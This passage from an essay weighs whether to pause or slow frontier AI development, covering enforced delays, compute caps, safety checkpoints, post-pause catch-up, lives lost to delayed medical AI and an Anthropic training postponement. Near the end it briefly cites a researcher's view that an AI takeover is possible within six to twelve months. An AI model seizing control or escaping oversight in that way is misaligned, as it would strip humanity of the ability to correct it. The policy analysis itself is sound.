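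His greatest worry about restraint is that enforcing it could concentrate too much power. Governments might merge AI development into a single project, or one country might use military superiority to impose the rules on the rest. Democracies might also fall behind authoritarian states that later use AI to dominate permanently. Either outcome could itself be an existential catastrophe on Ord's definition, so these risks should be compared with the risk from AI itself, but the formula above omits them. If a year of enforced delay added half a percentage point to the chance of permanent tyranny, the break-even would be about 0.6 percentage points instead of 0.08.

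### What happens when a pause ends

A rapid catch-up after a pause can reduce state risk, as in the earlier example of a five-year pause. But it increases transition risk, because developers reach the most dangerous advances in quick succession and have less time to prepare for each.

Anthropic's postponed training run may turn out to be a small example of reducing risk without much delaying dangerous capabilities. The postponement lasts at least six weeks, but Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model it delays those capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues in the meantime. He thinks the forecast slightly underestimates the delay. If it is nearly right, the benefit has to come from what Anthropic does with the six weeks. The company says it needs them mainly to protect the new AI model from theft and to improve its alignment,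 either of which could reduce the risk.

A longer pause could lead to faster progress once it ends. Suppose AI companies stop training larger models for a year but continue to buy chips and refine their methods, then make two years' progress in the following year. By the end of that second year, they have reached the level they would have reached without the pause. Researchers get an extra year to study the older models but only half as long to study each new one. If Amodei is right that researchers learn the most from the most capable models, this is probably a bad trade.

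Rules that limit speed continuously avoid some of the problems of a temporary pause. A waiting period applies to every new model, so there is no single date on which the race restarts. Governments could also cap the computing power that a company may use to train one model and raise the cap slowly. But as 80,000 Hours points out, better methods let companies do more under the same cap. Carlsmith therefore suggests designing limits that become stricter over time. That would be politically difficult, since the rules would have to tighten most after years in which nothing had gone wrong.

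Checkpoints are another option. Developers could work at any speed until a model showed a dangerous ability, and would then have to prove they could control it before going further. 80,000 Hours likes the logic, because the delay lasts only as long as the problem, but doubts that current safety tests are good enough. A model that fails a test also already exists, so someone could steal it. Lifland prefers limits on the computing power that companies devote to AI research, partly because disputes over whether a particular model is safe are hard to settle.

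### The case for going ahead

Delay would also mean that many people die of diseases AI could have cured. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI could eventually prevent a third of all deaths, each year's delay would lose about 20 million lives, or 0.25% of the world's population. For people alive today, a year's preparation would therefore have to lower a 20% launch risk by about 0.2 points to save as many lives as it lost. That is a larger reduction than humanity's survival alone would require, but a year that lowered the risk by a full point would save far more lives than it lost. Delay would lose fewer lives to the extent that existing models can do this medical work. 80,000 Hours argues that people have barely begun to use these models, and that they could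 transform medicine without becoming any more powerful.

Another argument is that now is the safest time to proceed because conditions may get worse. American companies are ahead, the leading ones have begun to let in outside evaluators, and only a few suppliers can make the most advanced chips. A long delay could leave more computing power in the hands of less careful developers. If that raised the risk at launch from 20% to 25%, and better research during the delay removed two points, the risk would still be higher, at 23%. However, Mowshowitz reports that the companies give the evaluators less than the full access of an employee, which makes them a weaker safeguard. A concentrated chip supply also makes restraint easier to enforce, so expecting it to end is as much a reason to slow down now as to hurry.

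The other version of the argument is that current systems are still too weak to end civilisation, so developers can safely continue until they have something more informative to study. This requires them to know when to stop, and estimates of how long they have are getting shorter. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Many others are sceptical of such short timelines. But if there is a real chance that he is right, developers who plan to stop later have to be ready to do so within months.

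Anthropic faces a decision of this kind in January 2027. It has said it will again postpone training its next model if its safeguards are not good enough by then, and for now the company itself decides what counts as good enough.
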